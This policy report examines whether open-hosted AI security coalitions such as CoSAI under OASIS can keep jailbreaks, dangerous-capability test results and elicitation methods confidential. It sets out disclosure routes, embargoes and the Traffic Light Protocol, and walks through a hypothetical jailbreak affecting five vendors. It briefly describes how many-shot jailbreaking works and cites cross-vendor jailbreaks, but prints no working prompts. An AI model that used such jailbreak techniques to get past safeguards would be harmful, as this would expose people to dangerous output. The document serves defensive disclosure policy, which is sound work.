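# Open-source foundations and confidential work on dangerous AI capabilities

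## Open hosts, closed forums and the conflict between them

An open host is an open-source foundation or standards body that gives shared technical projects a legal home, tools and rules, and expects the work to happen in public. Several coalitions of organisations working on AI security have open hosts, among them the Coalition for Secure AI, which is hosted by the standards body OASIS Open. But AI security work also uncovers hazardous information, which is true information that would help someone cause serious harm if it spread. This includes vulnerabilities (flaws in software or in an AI system that an attacker can use), jailbreaks (inputs that make an AI model give help its safeguards should block) and test results on weapons-related capabilities. Security teams often exchange such material in closed forums, which restrict membership and require members to keep what they hear confidential.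 It is unclear whether a coalition with an open host can also exchange such material confidentially, or whether the host's rules limit it to material that nobody could misuse.

### One flaw, many vendors

In April 2024 the AI developer Anthropic published *Many-shot jailbreaking*, which described a jailbreak that worked on its own models and those of other companies. According to the paper, Anthropic briefed other developers in advance and put mitigations on its own systems.

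Any company in that position can write to each rival privately, or hand the flaw to a neutral coordinator or a closed forum where the rivals already sit. It can also raise the flaw in an open-hosted coalition, where the message may end up in an archive that anyone can read. The private routes protect users while developers work on a fix, but they reach only the developers on the list, whereas the public route reaches everyone, including attackers, on the same day.

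A 2025 case shows how disclosure through a coordinator can work. Two people had each found a jailbreak that worked, with almost identical wording, on products from OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google, DeepSeek, Mistral and X. One of the jailbreaks also worked on Meta's. According to *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025), the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University notified five of the vendors on 6 March, Meta on 18 March and X on 8 April, and went public on 25 April. OpenAI therefore had fifty days' warning and X had seventeen. The coordinator wrote that various vendors had altered their services, but it included a statement only from DeepSeek, which called the first flaw a traditional jailbreak and not an architectural vulnerability. The notice does not show which products had been fixed when it was published.

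Finders often do not know that such a route exists. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts. Researchers had repeatedly asked the team where to report flaws that affected several developers. They usually needed to report to several places at once, each with its own form. The survey's four forms from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI accept reports only about the company's own systems, so a flaw in five rivals' models can require five reports. Eight of the 12 systems do some coordination with other organisations, but recipients do not pass reports on by default, and some finders post their jailbreaks on social media. Longpre and colleagues built a form that can send one report to many recipients. The software is open source, but the reporter decides who receives the report, which is an early sign that an open project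 can handle material that is not public.

### What an open host provides

The Eclipse Foundation is a typical open host. It has been a non-profit corporation since January 2004, when it became the steward of a community around software that IBM had started in 2001. It says it offers computing infrastructure, intellectual property checks, a development process and help in building an ecosystem of related products. The intellectual property checks make it safer for companies to reuse code that a competitor wrote. The foundation is also neutral, because no vendor owns the website, the issue tracker or the mailing lists.

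In return, projects have to work in the open. At Eclipse, according to *Open Source Rules of Engagement* (Beaton, 2012), this means that everyone takes part under the same rules, no rule may exclude a potential contributor, even a direct competitor, and discussions, minutes and plans are public.

Some of the reasons are practical. Outsiders can check visible work, join it, and build on the result without asking anyone. Answers on a public list are also searchable, which spares the maintainers from repeating them. The Linux Foundation's *Best Practices for Open Collaboration Communities* adds that public debate should bring out the best technical solutions, and that communities which hold strictly to it are often the most successful at building trust. The foundation is a host judging its own model and gives no data, though its view fits the habits of the projects concerned.

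Competition law is another reason for openness. When rivals meet in private, a regulator may suspect that they are fixing prices or dividing a market. The Linux Foundation's *Antitrust Policy* bars participants from discussing prices, product plans or confidential business strategy. They must keep to agendas and insist on accurate minutes, and working groups must publish draft requirements for comment by members and non-members. Linux Foundation Europe's *Antitrust Policy* makes openness part of the legal defence, saying that open technology yields public artefacts that promote technical progress and allow "everyone a fair share of the resulting benefit". That phrase closely follows the test in Article 101(3) of the EU treaty, which exempts some agreements between competitors from the ban on cartels.

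Neither policy lists security flaws among the forbidden subjects, so competition rules alone do not stop rivals from discussing a shared jailbreak in private. The minutes that the policies require go only to participants. The Linux Foundation's policy could still cause problems in two ways. Talk about a flaw may stray into plans for unreleased products. The foundation must also offer non-members, on reasonable terms, any members' material whose absence would put non-members at a significant competitive disadvantage, and an early warning about a serious flaw might well count as such material.

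Export law also gives open-source projects a reason to work in public. The US Export Administration Regulations restrict the transfer of some software and technical information abroad, but they exempt what is "published", meaning available to the public without limits on further distribution. The Linux Foundation's *The EAR and Open Source Software* relies on this exemption for the code and specifications of its projects. The foundation's best practices warn that a private exchange of technical information may fall outside it. Plenty of private exchange is lawful on other grounds, but an international project that works in secret loses its simplest legal protection. Stanley (2022), in *linux-distros list policy and Linux kernel*, reported that vulnerability managers at large open-source projects were worried about this problem because they found the exceptions for vulnerability disclosure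 in new US rules too vague to rely on.

Publication at an open host is also close to irreversible. The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the definition of open source, treats every message to its public forums as published by the sender and any attached confidentiality notice as void. Under its *Policy on Public Communications and Archives* (2016), it refuses most requests to edit the archive and notes that third parties hold copies anyway. It won't remove even a posted password and advises changing the password instead, which makes the published copy useless, but there is no equivalent remedy for a published recipe for a weapon.

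### The Eclipse exception

The Eclipse Foundation's *Private Channels* calls private channels "an anti-pattern in open source", and the foundation provides none for project work. The two exceptions are channels for security issues "while they are in quarantine" and closed channels for the committees of its working groups.

The security exception is narrow. The governing policy, which the Eclipse Foundation (2024) revised in November of that year, lets a project's security team request a confidential channel and use it only to work out the details of fixing an undisclosed vulnerability. Once the vulnerability is public, discussion returns to public channels. Projects should resolve a vulnerability within three months. Their leaders and the foundation's security team can extend that period, but every vulnerability must eventually become public. An older summary, the Eclipse Foundation's *Vulnerabilities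 and Responsible Disclosure*, required disclosure after three months whether or not a fix existed.

This exception is of limited use to AI coalitions for two reasons. First, it covers only flaws in the host's own software. The Eclipse Foundation's baseline policy, for example, applies to the source code and released artefacts of Eclipse projects, so a company could not use it to report a jailbreak that works on five competitors' commercial models. Second, the exception assumes that secrecy will end, which suits a bug with a patch on the way much better than a finding that stays dangerous after everyone responsible has heard about it.

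### Embargoes and coordinated disclosure

The Eclipse exception is based on coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which whoever finds a flaw reports it privately to those who can fix it, and the details become public once a fix exists or a deadline passes. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024) traces thirty years of this practice in cybersecurity and argues that existing disclosure procedures have no precedent for flaws in machine-learning models, whose impact is harder to evaluate.

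At Eclipse, a person who finds a flaw reports it privately in plain text, without attachments, because an attachment could be used to attack whoever opens it. The foundation's security team makes a first assessment and sends the report to the affected project. The project's own security team confirms the flaw, judges its severity and prepares a fix or workaround. The project releases the fix through its normal channel and then publishes the details, ideally right away.

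An embargo is an agreement to keep the flaw secret, usually until a fix is released. It can last a few hours for an easy repair or years for a complex hardware flaw, according to the Eclipse Foundation's *Best Practices Related to Embargoes*. When one flaw affects several projects, they agree on a common release date, because the first to publish a fix exposes all the others. Participants develop the fix in private copies of the code and keep any hint of it out of public commit messages and project chat. When the embargo ends, they should make the private tickets public. So open-source projects already have a way to run a small closed forum internally, for a limited time and purpose.

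### What a closed forum provides

A standing closed forum sustains such an arrangement. Its organisers vet who joins, so members know who will read their messages. Members accept a duty of confidentiality, by contract or as a condition of entry, and talk through restricted lists, calls or platforms. They can therefore share unfinished findings, or a flaw with no foreseeable fix, without triggering a publication deadline. However, outsiders cannot check the work, and an affected developer who is not a member may hear nothing.

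Members of such a forum need a quick way to mark how widely each item may be shared. Most security teams use the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP), a set of labels that the sender puts on a message or document. FIRST, an international association of incident-response teams, maintains the protocol and released version 2.0 in August 2022. The labels below follow FIRST's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)*.

| Label | Who may have the information | When a sender may choose it |
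|---|---|---|
| TLP:RED | The individual recipients only; at a meeting, the people present | Acting on it carries significant risk to the privacy, reputation or operations of the organisations involved |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know | As for AMBER, where the sender wants to leave out clients |
| TLP:AMBER | People who need to know in the recipient's organisation and among its clients | Others must help to act on it, but it carries risk outside the organisations involved |
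| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's wider community, though never through public channels | It helps to raise awareness across that community |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone | It carries little or no foreseeable risk of misuse |

FIRST counts four labels and treats AMBER+STRICT as a variant of AMBER. Recipients who want to share information more widely than its label allows must ask the sender.

The labels have no legal force of their own. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency's *Traffic Light Protocol 2.0 User Guide* (2022) describes TLP as "not legally binding" and assumes that sender and recipient have already agreed to protect the information. Forwarding a RED message breaks a convention, but it breaks the law only if a contract or some other rule forbids it. In a closed forum, the duty to protect information therefore comes from the membership agreement, and the label only specifies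 how far that duty extends.

FIRST also defined RED and AMBER by the risk to the organisations involved. That test makes sense for a hospital with a compromised server. But a jailbreak that yields instructions for a weapon mostly endangers people outside those organisations, so the sender has to stretch the definitions to cover it.

Open hosts also use the labels. The Eclipse security team recommends only RED, AMBER and CLEAR to its projects, and redefines AMBER to limit sharing to the security teams of projects that a flaw may affect. It doesn't explain why it drops GREEN, but the reason may be that GREEN is for a community with a boundary and non-public channels, and an open-source project normally has neither.

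### Four meanings of "open"

The Linux Foundation acknowledges in its best practices that it uses "open" for many things, from a licence to a style of discussion. When handling hazardous information, it helps to distinguish four meanings. Open membership means that anyone who accepts the rules can take part. Open proceedings mean that outsiders can follow the discussion as it happens or read the record afterwards. Open output means that anyone can read and reuse the finished product. Open rules mean that outsiders can find out how the body admits members, handles secrets and makes decisions, even if everything else is closed.

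A body can be open in its membership, rules, proceedings or output without being open in all four. An Eclipse project under embargo temporarily closes part of its proceedings but keeps its rules and eventual output open. The CERT Coordination Center worked on the 2025 jailbreaks in private and then published a notice. Only open proceedings and open output directly expose dangerous details to strangers. Open membership does so indirectly, since a confidential mailing list protects very little if anyone can join it, while open rules reveal nothing an attacker could use.

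These bodies combine the four in different ways. OASIS Open, which hosts the Coalition for Secure AI, makes its projects' records public. In the Linux community, maintainers learn of unpatched flaws through private lists. Within the Linux Foundation itself, Akrites handles vulnerabilities confidentially. The Shared AI Findings Exchange, which operates inside an open alliance, takes confidential incident reports. MLCommons and the AI Alliance produce public benchmarks with secret questions. The Frontier Model Forum is a closed forum for leading developers, including OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and has a new framework for rating the severity of jailbreaks (Kumari, *Explained*). Governments run their own channels for AI threats and for tests of dangerous capabilities.

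## Which information is dangerous to share, and for how long

An open-hosted coalition has to sort its material before deciding where to discuss it. Some material is dangerous for a few weeks, until a fix is released, and some stays dangerous indefinitely.

### Data, ideas and attention

Much of the vocabulary comes from *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011), a philosopher's catalogue of the ways knowledge can do harm. *Information Hazards* defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. This is much broader than the AI security sense of hazardous information, since it also covers film spoilers. Bostrom didn't try to weigh the harms against the benefits of the same knowledge.

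Nick Bostrom sorts information hazards partly by how the information spreads. A data hazard lies in specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard is a general idea that is dangerous even without specifics, because a capable reader can work out the details, and proof that something is possible may encourage others to attempt it. An attention hazard arises when someone draws notice to a potent idea, even one that is already public. An adversary must search among countless ways to do harm, and experts who publish a ranking of the worst threats shorten that search.

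Attention hazards are awkward for a security coalition because ranking threats is a large part of its job. Clumsy secrecy can make them worse, since an adversary who notices that someone is hiding an idea may conclude that it is valuable. Bostrom's example is Peter Wright's *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

He also sorted hazards by their effect. Information can strengthen an adversary (an enemy hazard), strengthen a business rival (a competitiveness hazard), or damage someone's reputation (an embarrassment hazard). One test report can pose all three hazards to the company that wrote it, but only the enemy hazard gives the public a reason to want the report kept secret.

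### When publication helps attackers more than defenders

In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the largest versions of its text generator GPT-2 because it feared people would use them to mass-produce fake news and reviews. Critics borrowed arguments from computer security, saying that attackers would build their own version anyway, that defenders needed access to the tool to study it, and that obscurity offers no protection. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) built a framework for assessing whether those arguments carry over to AI.

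When assessing how much a publication would help attackers, Shevlane and Dafoe first consider whether attackers would get the knowledge anyway, by discovering it themselves or learning it from each other. If so, publishing adds little. They reject a popular variant of this argument, that another research team will soon publish the same result. They argue that a researcher should instead ask what the whole field ought to decide. That question suits a coalition well because a coalition's rules bind many researchers at once.

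Attackers must also be able to use what they read. This depends on whether they follow and understand the research, and on how much more money, equipment and skill they need to apply it. It also depends on whether defensive knowledge can be used to attack, as when the design of a detector shows people how to evade it. Publication therefore gives the most help to attackers in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to apply a finding but could not have made it themselves. Ready-to-run code extends the zone to people with very little skill.

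Defenders face the same two tests, and three more factors apply to them:

- how many extra people will look for a solution once the problem is known
- whether an effective solution exists at all
- how hard the solution is to spread (a website's owner can repair it for every visitor at once, while a remedy that requires millions of people to change their locks may never arrive)

Publishing a software flaw after a grace period makes sense on nearly every count. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it. Attackers also have a fair chance of finding the flaw themselves.

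In some fields, publishing dangerous information may do little to help defenders. In 2003 a computer security researcher showed how to derive a building's master key from any of its ordinary keys. The only simple remedy was to give up master keys, and locksmiths called him irresponsible. A centrifuge blueprint helps a country enrich uranium but doesn't help anyone build better bunkers against a nuclear attack. Research on making a virus helps defenders mainly if they can develop a vaccine or treatment in reasonable time.

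Shevlane and Dafoe argued that AI misuse is often harder to defend against than a software flaw because it exploits social habits. Criminals had already used synthetic speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone, and nobody can patch people's habit of recognising each other by voice. Detection software is of limited help because attackers can train their systems to evade it, and screening calls for fake voices would mean surveillance and false alarms. The best-resourced defenders, such as Facebook, would probably have discovered the relevant insights without publication. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would reduce security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. They did not weigh the other benefits of open science.

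Their examples were systems that imitate people, but much of what an AI security coalition handles is different. A jailbreak on a model that runs on the developer's own servers resembles a flaw in a website, because the developer can change the model for all users at once. If anyone can download the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work), the developer can't fix the copies people have already downloaded. So the balance between the benefits and harms of sharing depends more on the particular item than on whether it concerns AI.

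### Secrets that expire and secrets that last

The same questions can be put to six kinds of material that a coalition might receive.

| Material | Who gains if it spreads | Does a fix exist? | When the danger ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| A patchable software flaw | Attackers before the patch, users after it | Yes, often within weeks | When users have installed the patch |
| A jailbreak | People seeking help that the model refuses; developers whose models share the weakness | In part: developers can block it on their own servers but cannot recall downloaded models | When it no longer works on any model that could do serious harm |
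| Intelligence on an attacker | Other likely targets; the attacker, who learns what defenders know | Defenders can block the attacker's accounts and tools | When the attacker changes methods or stops |
| A dangerous-capability test result | Governments, researchers and the public; attackers choosing a model | Safeguards on the model, or defences outside it | When those safeguards or defences work; many headline results carry little danger from the start |
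| The method that elicited the capability | Evaluators repeating the test; attackers with a similar model | Usually none, because the method may work on other models | No foreseeable end |
| General defensive guidance | Defenders, especially small ones | It is the fix, or part of it | Little danger to begin with |

A software flaw is the clearest example of a secret that expires, though the expiry date is uncertain because someone else may find the flaw during the embargo and some users install patches late. Intelligence on an attacker often expires sooner. A list of accounts the attacker has abandoned is of little use to either side, but the method defenders used to spot them may stay sensitive for longer.

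It is harder to judge how dangerous a jailbreak is to share, and for how long. A wording stops working when developers block it, but a reworded version may exploit the same weakness. The danger also depends on what the model can produce, so a jailbreak that yields only rude jokes today could yield seriously harmful output from a more capable model.

Under the Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025), details of how to exploit a specific model stay private at first and may be shared more widely once the developer has patched the weakness or after a preset time, such as twelve months. A time limit suits a hosted model that the developer will have replaced by then, but it is a poor fit for a downloadable model because people can keep using the vulnerable copies.

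Elicitation methods are the clearest case for lasting secrecy on the list. To find out what a model can do at its best, evaluators may train it further on specialised material or connect it to other software. Someone planning an attack could do the same. The Forum recommends sharing such details only among trusted experts, though many of the experts it consulted wanted them public. Without the method, outsiders can't tell whether a low score reflects a weak model or an inadequate test. As a compromise, the Forum suggests that developers might publish the number of hours they spent, or general principles such as the use of tools.

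A recipe for eliciting a dangerous capability from a model stays dangerous for a long time, so an embargo only delays the harm unless defenders use the delay to build protections. The Eclipse Foundation's rule of eventual publication would be reckless for such a recipe.

### Buying time for defenders

*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) adapts vulnerability disclosure to AI capabilities. It covers capabilities that pose a serious risk to security or public safety, such as helping a non-expert to make a biological weapon, though some are also useful for defence. Under the proposal, whoever finds such a capability, whether a developer, a hired evaluator or an independent researcher, reports it to a coordinator, ideally inside the US government. The coordinator passes serious reports to defenders, including government agencies, AI companies and firms that synthesise DNA,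 so that they have as much time as possible to respond before the capability becomes public. The proposal draws on interviews with 66 experts.

In one of two invented scenarios, a company finds during training that its model can discover and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure by itself. It tells the coordinator, and the government and the company use the model to find those flaws and get them patched. When a hostile state builds a similar model a year later, its attacks have little effect. The information no longer needs to be secret, because the capability was dangerous only while the flaws were unpatched.

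The other scenario involves an AI tool for designing viruses, whose designs could also get past DNA suppliers' checks on orders. A much broader set of actors may have a similar tool within six to twelve months. Agencies test the finding in a laboratory, ask the developer to restrict access, and work with suppliers on better screening. These steps lower the risk, but none fixes the problem the way a patch would. The delay is useful only to the extent that defences improve in the meantime, and a design that gets out will still be dangerous afterwards.

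The proposal also lists reasons people keep such findings to themselves. Companies worry that a recipient will leak trade secrets or damage their reputation. Testers may face legal trouble. For instance, if a model infers classified nuclear information, US secrecy law might treat the person who prompted it as an unauthorised recipient, though how that law applies to AI is unsettled.

Reports of AI flaws raise similar problems. Longpre and colleagues define a flaw as anything that lets a system violate a stated or implied policy on safety, security or other unwanted effects, so their reporting form covers far more than dangerous capabilities. Of the 12 existing systems they compared, nine allow public disclosure and only three accept anonymous reports. The systems also have different rules for passing reports to others. If a researcher sends the same jailbreak to several recipients, one may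 therefore be free to publish it while another is trying to keep it from spreading.

Some material is illegal to possess, whatever the recipient's intentions. Sexual images of children are the main example, and child-safety experts warned Longpre and colleagues that people reporting an AI flaw could distribute them by accident. Only one of the 12 systems has guidance on this. Labelling the material confidential does not help, because the recipients also commit an offence.

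### One biology test in four parts

Information that must stay secret indefinitely has to be protected by limiting who sees it. Most evaluations also contain a good deal that is safe to publish, so they don't need to be withheld entirely. The Frontier Model Forum's tiers divide the contents into information for the public, information for trusted networks, and private information for those responsible for safeguarding the system. Trusted networks can include government agencies, researchers, other developers and key vendors. As a precaution, information moves to a wider audience only when there is high confidence that it won't create a hazard.

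*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) addresses the public side of the same problem by setting a standard for reporting how an AI model did on chemical and biological benchmarks. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues refined its 28 criteria with 23 experts from government, industry, universities and civil society. A report earns one point, half a point or nothing on each criterion. The score measures how well a company has described its tests, so a report on a poor test can score well if it lets readers see that the test is poor.

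Suppose that a developer wants to know whether its model can give expert advice on virology experiments that have gone wrong.

**The main finding** can usually be public. The Forum recommends publishing accuracy, the general level of risk before and after safeguards, and the scores of any human participants, unless the findings confirm a specific new threat or an exploitable weakness. STREAM adds a measure of uncertainty, the number of runs and what each range of scores would mean. In its example answer, the developer registers in advance that a score below 60 per cent, the level of undergraduate science students, would be strong evidence that the model lacks the capability, while a higher score would call for more tests.

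**The threat model** is an account of who might misuse the system, how, and with what resources. Under STREAM, the public report should name the type of attacker, the route of misuse and the AI capabilities involved. The Forum would share fully specified threat models only with trusted networks, and keep the most severe ones mostly private. The line between an outline and a full specification is unclear. For example, STREAM's sample text includes the attackers' level of education and a budget of about $15,000, and a cautious reviewer might cut both.

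**The test questions** should be shared with fewer people. Both documents call for publishing one example question, with dangerous details such as the name of the virus blacked out. STREAM also calls for the developer to state how many questions there were and whether the example is typical. The Forum would share the full private set with developers, evaluators and national-security bodies that need it, and perhaps with a trusted network. Test designers also withhold questions to stop models from learning the answers in training.

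**The model's answers** are the most dangerous part if the model does well, because a correct answer to a hazardous question amounts to instructions. Little of such an answer can be made public, and STREAM's sample removes roughly a thousand words of laboratory procedure from a single one. The Forum's tiers have no separate entry for answers. They should go only to those who have to grade them or act on them, such as the evaluator, the developer and, in serious cases, a government agency. The twelve-month timer shouldn't apply, because patching the model doesn't make the instructions less usable.

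McCaslin and colleagues recommend that when details are too sensitive to publish, developers give them to an independent third party, such as a government AI safety institute, and include a statement from that party in the report. The public then learns that someone outside the company has seen the withheld details, though how much reassurance this provides depends on the third party's competence and independence.

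Sorting information by category works only up to a point, because the right audience can depend on the result. The Frontier Model Forum marks eight of its 18 categories as dependent on results, including the names of the models tested. Some experts want more openness when a developer claims that its model lacks a capability, since there is less to hide and outsiders have a claim to check. If a model crosses a danger threshold, researchers may publish little beyond the overall level of risk. A team that keeps its working files in a public repository can't choose what to share based on the results, because they are public before anyone has judged them. According to its *AI-Bio Workstream*, the Forum publishes material there only after careful review by domain experts.

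### The case against secrecy

Bostrom warns that the dangers of ignorance are often greater than those of knowledge, and that restrictions on information have often served special interests. He quotes Arthur Kantrowitz, who argued that insiders gain status and power from access to secrets, and so naturally see publication as a threat to national security. Kantrowitz thought that openness in peacetime would make a country stronger, even in purely military terms.

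Companies have an obvious motive to claim that embarrassing information is dangerous to share. McCaslin and colleagues recall that Volkswagen manipulated emissions tests, and that Merck obscured worrying data about its drug Vioxx for five years while patients took it. Publishing that information would not have helped anyone build a weapon. But when an AI company withholds a result, outsiders can't tell whether it is dangerous or merely bad for business. A company can also mislead by reporting selectively, for example by describing only how a model behaves with its safeguards on, when a later jailbreak might remove them.

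The Forum's tiers don't fully separate safety motives from commercial ones. They restrict some test methods because they are sensitive and others because they are proprietary, and they keep training data private because of both misuse and proprietary concerns. Trade secrets may deserve protection, but an open-hosted coalition that accepted "hazard" as a reason for secrecy would need to know whether it was protecting hazardous information or a trade secret. Independent review helps because a company that withholds a result for being dangerous loses little by showing it to a government institute, unlike a company that is hiding a failure.

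Fear of embarrassment can also be a reason for private discussion. Bostrom cites a study of the US Federal Reserve's monetary policy committee, which found that members voiced less dissent once the Fed began publishing detailed transcripts, and that the quality of debate seemed to fall. AI companies may also admit failures to their peers that they would not describe on a public mailing list. Encouraging candour is a reasonable case for a closed meeting, but nobody should present it as protection against attackers.

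Small developers have the strongest complaint. Shevlane and Dafoe discounted part of the defensive value of publication because the likely defenders, large technology companies, could make the discoveries themselves. A small company that builds on someone else's downloadable model usually can't. It also may not belong to a trusted network, and the Forum doesn't explain who decides which developers qualify. A statement that an independent institute has seen the details reassures the public, but the company can't learn from it what to repair.

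Shevlane and Dafoe suggest a partial answer: put extra effort into defensive tools and best practice, and publish those rather than the attack. A coalition could describe a class of jailbreak and release a filter against it while withholding the prompts that work. But attackers can study a public filter to learn what it misses.

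## OASIS Open: rules that make project records public

OASIS Open is a non-profit standards body that hosts work on cybersecurity, cloud computing, cryptography and many other subjects. Groups can work there in two main ways. A technical committee writes a standard, and only OASIS members can join it. An open project develops code and documents under open-source licences and may later propose some of its work as a formal standard. CoSAI, the Coalition for Secure AI, is an open project, so its members work under OASIS's *Open Project Rules*, which the OASIS board approved in June 2022. There is no sign of a later version.

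An open project has sponsors, contributors and maintainers. Sponsors are organisations that pay annual dues, and each can appoint one voting member to the project's governing board. Contributors supply text and code. Maintainers edit the repositories, which store the project's files online, along with their earlier versions and a list of issues (questions, bug reports and proposals).

### The rules clause by clause

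Clause 4.1 lets any person, OASIS member or not, comment on a project's work or report bugs. Clause 4.2 requires anyone who wants to supply something more substantial to sign a contributor agreement, and if they represent an organisation, it must sign too. These agreements settle licensing questions. The rules don't provide for any check on who the contributor is or why they want to join.

Under clause 8.3, each project has at least one official mailing list, and anyone may subscribe. OASIS's technical committees allow only members to subscribe to their lists, but the public can still read the archives.

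Clause 9.1 matters most for hazardous information. It requires projects to keep contributions, comments, decisions, documents and records of discussion on tools that OASIS has designated or authorised, and bars them from holding "official business or technical discussions" on any other system. It also requires that "All Project Tools shall be publicly visible" and that mailing lists and threaded discussions have public archives. A project therefore can't move a sensitive conversation to a private chat server that OASIS hasn't designated, or ask for a private version of a designated tool.

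Clauses 7.2 and 9.2 make the record permanent. Maintainers may mark a contribution as outdated, but no one may delete it, and its original form must stay available. OASIS promises never to inhibit free access to a repository's contents, and this promise binds its successors. Under clause 9.3, the repository stays open after the project closes.

Clause 10.2 covers meetings of the governing board and any technical steering committee. The chair must schedule them in advance using OASIS's tools and should arrange them so that as many contributors can attend as is logistically feasible. A note of the outcomes must be posted publicly. Any board member or contributor excluded from a meeting can appeal to the OASIS official who administers open projects.

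Clause 15.1 puts everything in a repository under a licence that the project picks from an approved list, which includes the Apache, MIT and Creative Commons Attribution licences. Anyone may use the contents on those terms. Clause 17.1 extends the licence to issues and comments "of any kind". Individual contributors sign an agreement accepting that all open projects are public and that OASIS may keep a permanent record of their contributions and redistribute it freely, and their employers accept the same terms.

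An open project therefore has open membership, proceedings, output and rules. The clauses reinforce one another, which is clear when a member brings in something dangerous.

### A jailbreak that affects five vendors

Suppose a sponsor's testers find a prompt that makes their company's model give detailed help with a dangerous task. The prompt also works on four competitors' models, and anyone who pastes it in gets the same result. All five companies sponsor the same open project, and their security staff know one another from its meetings, so the project seems like the natural place to raise the problem.

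An engineer opens an issue in one of the project's repositories and includes the prompt so that the other vendors can reproduce the result. Clause 9.1 makes the issue public immediately. GitHub, which hosts the repositories, also emails the text to everyone who follows that repository. The repository's licence covers issues, so readers are allowed to copy and republish the prompt.

An hour later the engineer realises the mistake and asks a maintainer to take the issue down. The maintainer can close it or mark it as outdated, but clause 9.2 forbids deleting it, and the original wording has to stay available. In most projects this rule protects contributors by preventing maintainers from hiding criticism or altering the record, but here it keeps a working attack public while five companies look for a fix.

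An engineer who emails sensitive information to the project's official list can't know who will receive it, because anyone can subscribe and a copy goes into the public archive. OASIS's *Mailing List Guidelines and Procedures* warn people to consider the long-term effects of disclosing sensitive information, because messages stay public "in perpetuity", both in OASIS's archive and in related archiving projects.

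Apart from spam, OASIS removes messages only in cases of extreme need arising from legal threats or a risk to physical safety. A jailbreak that produces instructions for a weapon might qualify as a physical risk, but one that produces convincing fraudulent emails probably wouldn't. The sender would have to justify the removal to OASIS staff in detail, and by then every subscriber would have a copy.

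A more careful engineer asks the chair for ten minutes at the next governing board meeting. The chair has to announce the meeting in advance and should let contributors attend. If the engineer reads out the prompt or shows it on a slide, everyone present can write it down. The slide is also a project document, so clause 9.1 requires it to be on a public tool. OASIS includes no duty of confidentiality in the agreement that sponsors sign, and says there that it does not vary its standard terms, so a company can't negotiate one.

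The engineer could instead say only that several vendors' models share a weakness and ask the vendors' security teams to get in touch. This is by far the best option inside the project, because it reveals very little and moves the conversation somewhere private. The chair's public note may still record that members discussed an unfixed weakness common to several models. That would create a small attention hazard, since attackers would learn that prompts that work on one of these models are worth trying on the others.

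Once all five vendors had blocked the prompt, the project could safely accept an account of the weakness and the defence as an ordinary contribution. The permanent public record would then help smaller developers who had heard nothing during the embargo. So the rules cause problems mainly while the vendors are still working to block the prompt. But if one of the models is downloadable, publishing the prompt may never be safe.

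### Gaps in the rules

The rules contain several gaps through which members might try to discuss the jailbreak privately.

Meeting records can be very brief. Clause 10.2 requires only a note of the outcomes. OASIS's general *Committee Operations Process* (2022) likewise requires minutes to record attendance and any actions taken, but not detailed discussions. *Best practices for meeting minutes v1.0*, also from OASIS, describes the requirements for technical committees as "deliberately minimal". Sponsors can therefore speak more freely in a meeting than on a mailing list, with less risk of embarrassment. For example, a company might admit that its model failed a test, or that a fix took three months, without its words being archived.

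A thin record is much weaker protection against attackers, because it doesn't limit who attends the meeting. A chair who kept contributors out to protect a secret would risk an appeal. Technical work on a jailbreak is also hard to do by speech alone. The many-shot jailbreak that Anthropic described in 2024 fills the prompt with a long series of invented exchanges, which would be impractical to dictate over a call. The vendors would need to exchange the text, their test results and drafts of a filter, all of which are documents that clause 9.1 covers.

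Under clause 9.2, OASIS also has no obligation to maintain anything that it is "legally required to remove from publication". This would cover illegal images, or stolen code subject to a court order. It would not cover most jailbreaks, because publishing a prompt is usually lawful even when the answers it produces are dangerous. Removal also happens after publication, when people may already have made copies, as the open licence encourages them to do.

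Another gap is in OASIS's handbook for open projects, where OASIS says that projects may request private team discussions on GitHub if needed, but that it expects them to conduct their business in public view. This permission is hard to reconcile with clause 9.1, which makes no exception for private tools. The handbook supplements the rules, so it presumably can't override them, and the most likely use for a private thread is housekeeping, such as discussing whether someone would make a good maintainer. A project that used one to discuss jailbreaks would be relying on a single sentence in a guide, and the participants would not have promised anyone to keep the contents secret.

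The largest gap in the rules is that they cover only the project's own business. Two sponsors' security teams can call each other about flaws in their products without OASIS's permission. They can also sign a confidentiality agreement, set up an encrypted channel and invite the other three vendors. After a year on the same committees, they may trust each other enough to do this quickly.

But the project provides no rules or procedures for that conversation, so the companies must decide for themselves who may join, what happens to someone who leaks, when the embargo ends and how to stay within competition law. A developer who contributes to the project but has no contacts among the sponsors may never hear of it. The arrangement also becomes questionable under clause 9.1 if it is too closely tied to the project. If the project's chairs convened the private group every month and its drafts became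 the project's guidance, a contributor could reasonably complain that the project was holding its technical discussions on a system OASIS hasn't designated.

The safer course is for companies to keep their exchange private and contribute only the general lesson to the project. For example, the vendors could fix the jailbreak among themselves, and one of them could later propose a paragraph for the project's guidance on testing models against that class of attack. The rules don't require contributors to hand over the private work behind a public contribution. However, outsiders then can't check the evidence for the advice.

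A project also can't use its own rules to avoid these limits. Under the *Committee Operations Process*, a committee may not adopt standing rules that conflict with OASIS board policies, and OASIS's administrators may rescind any that do.

### The exception for flaws in OASIS's own work

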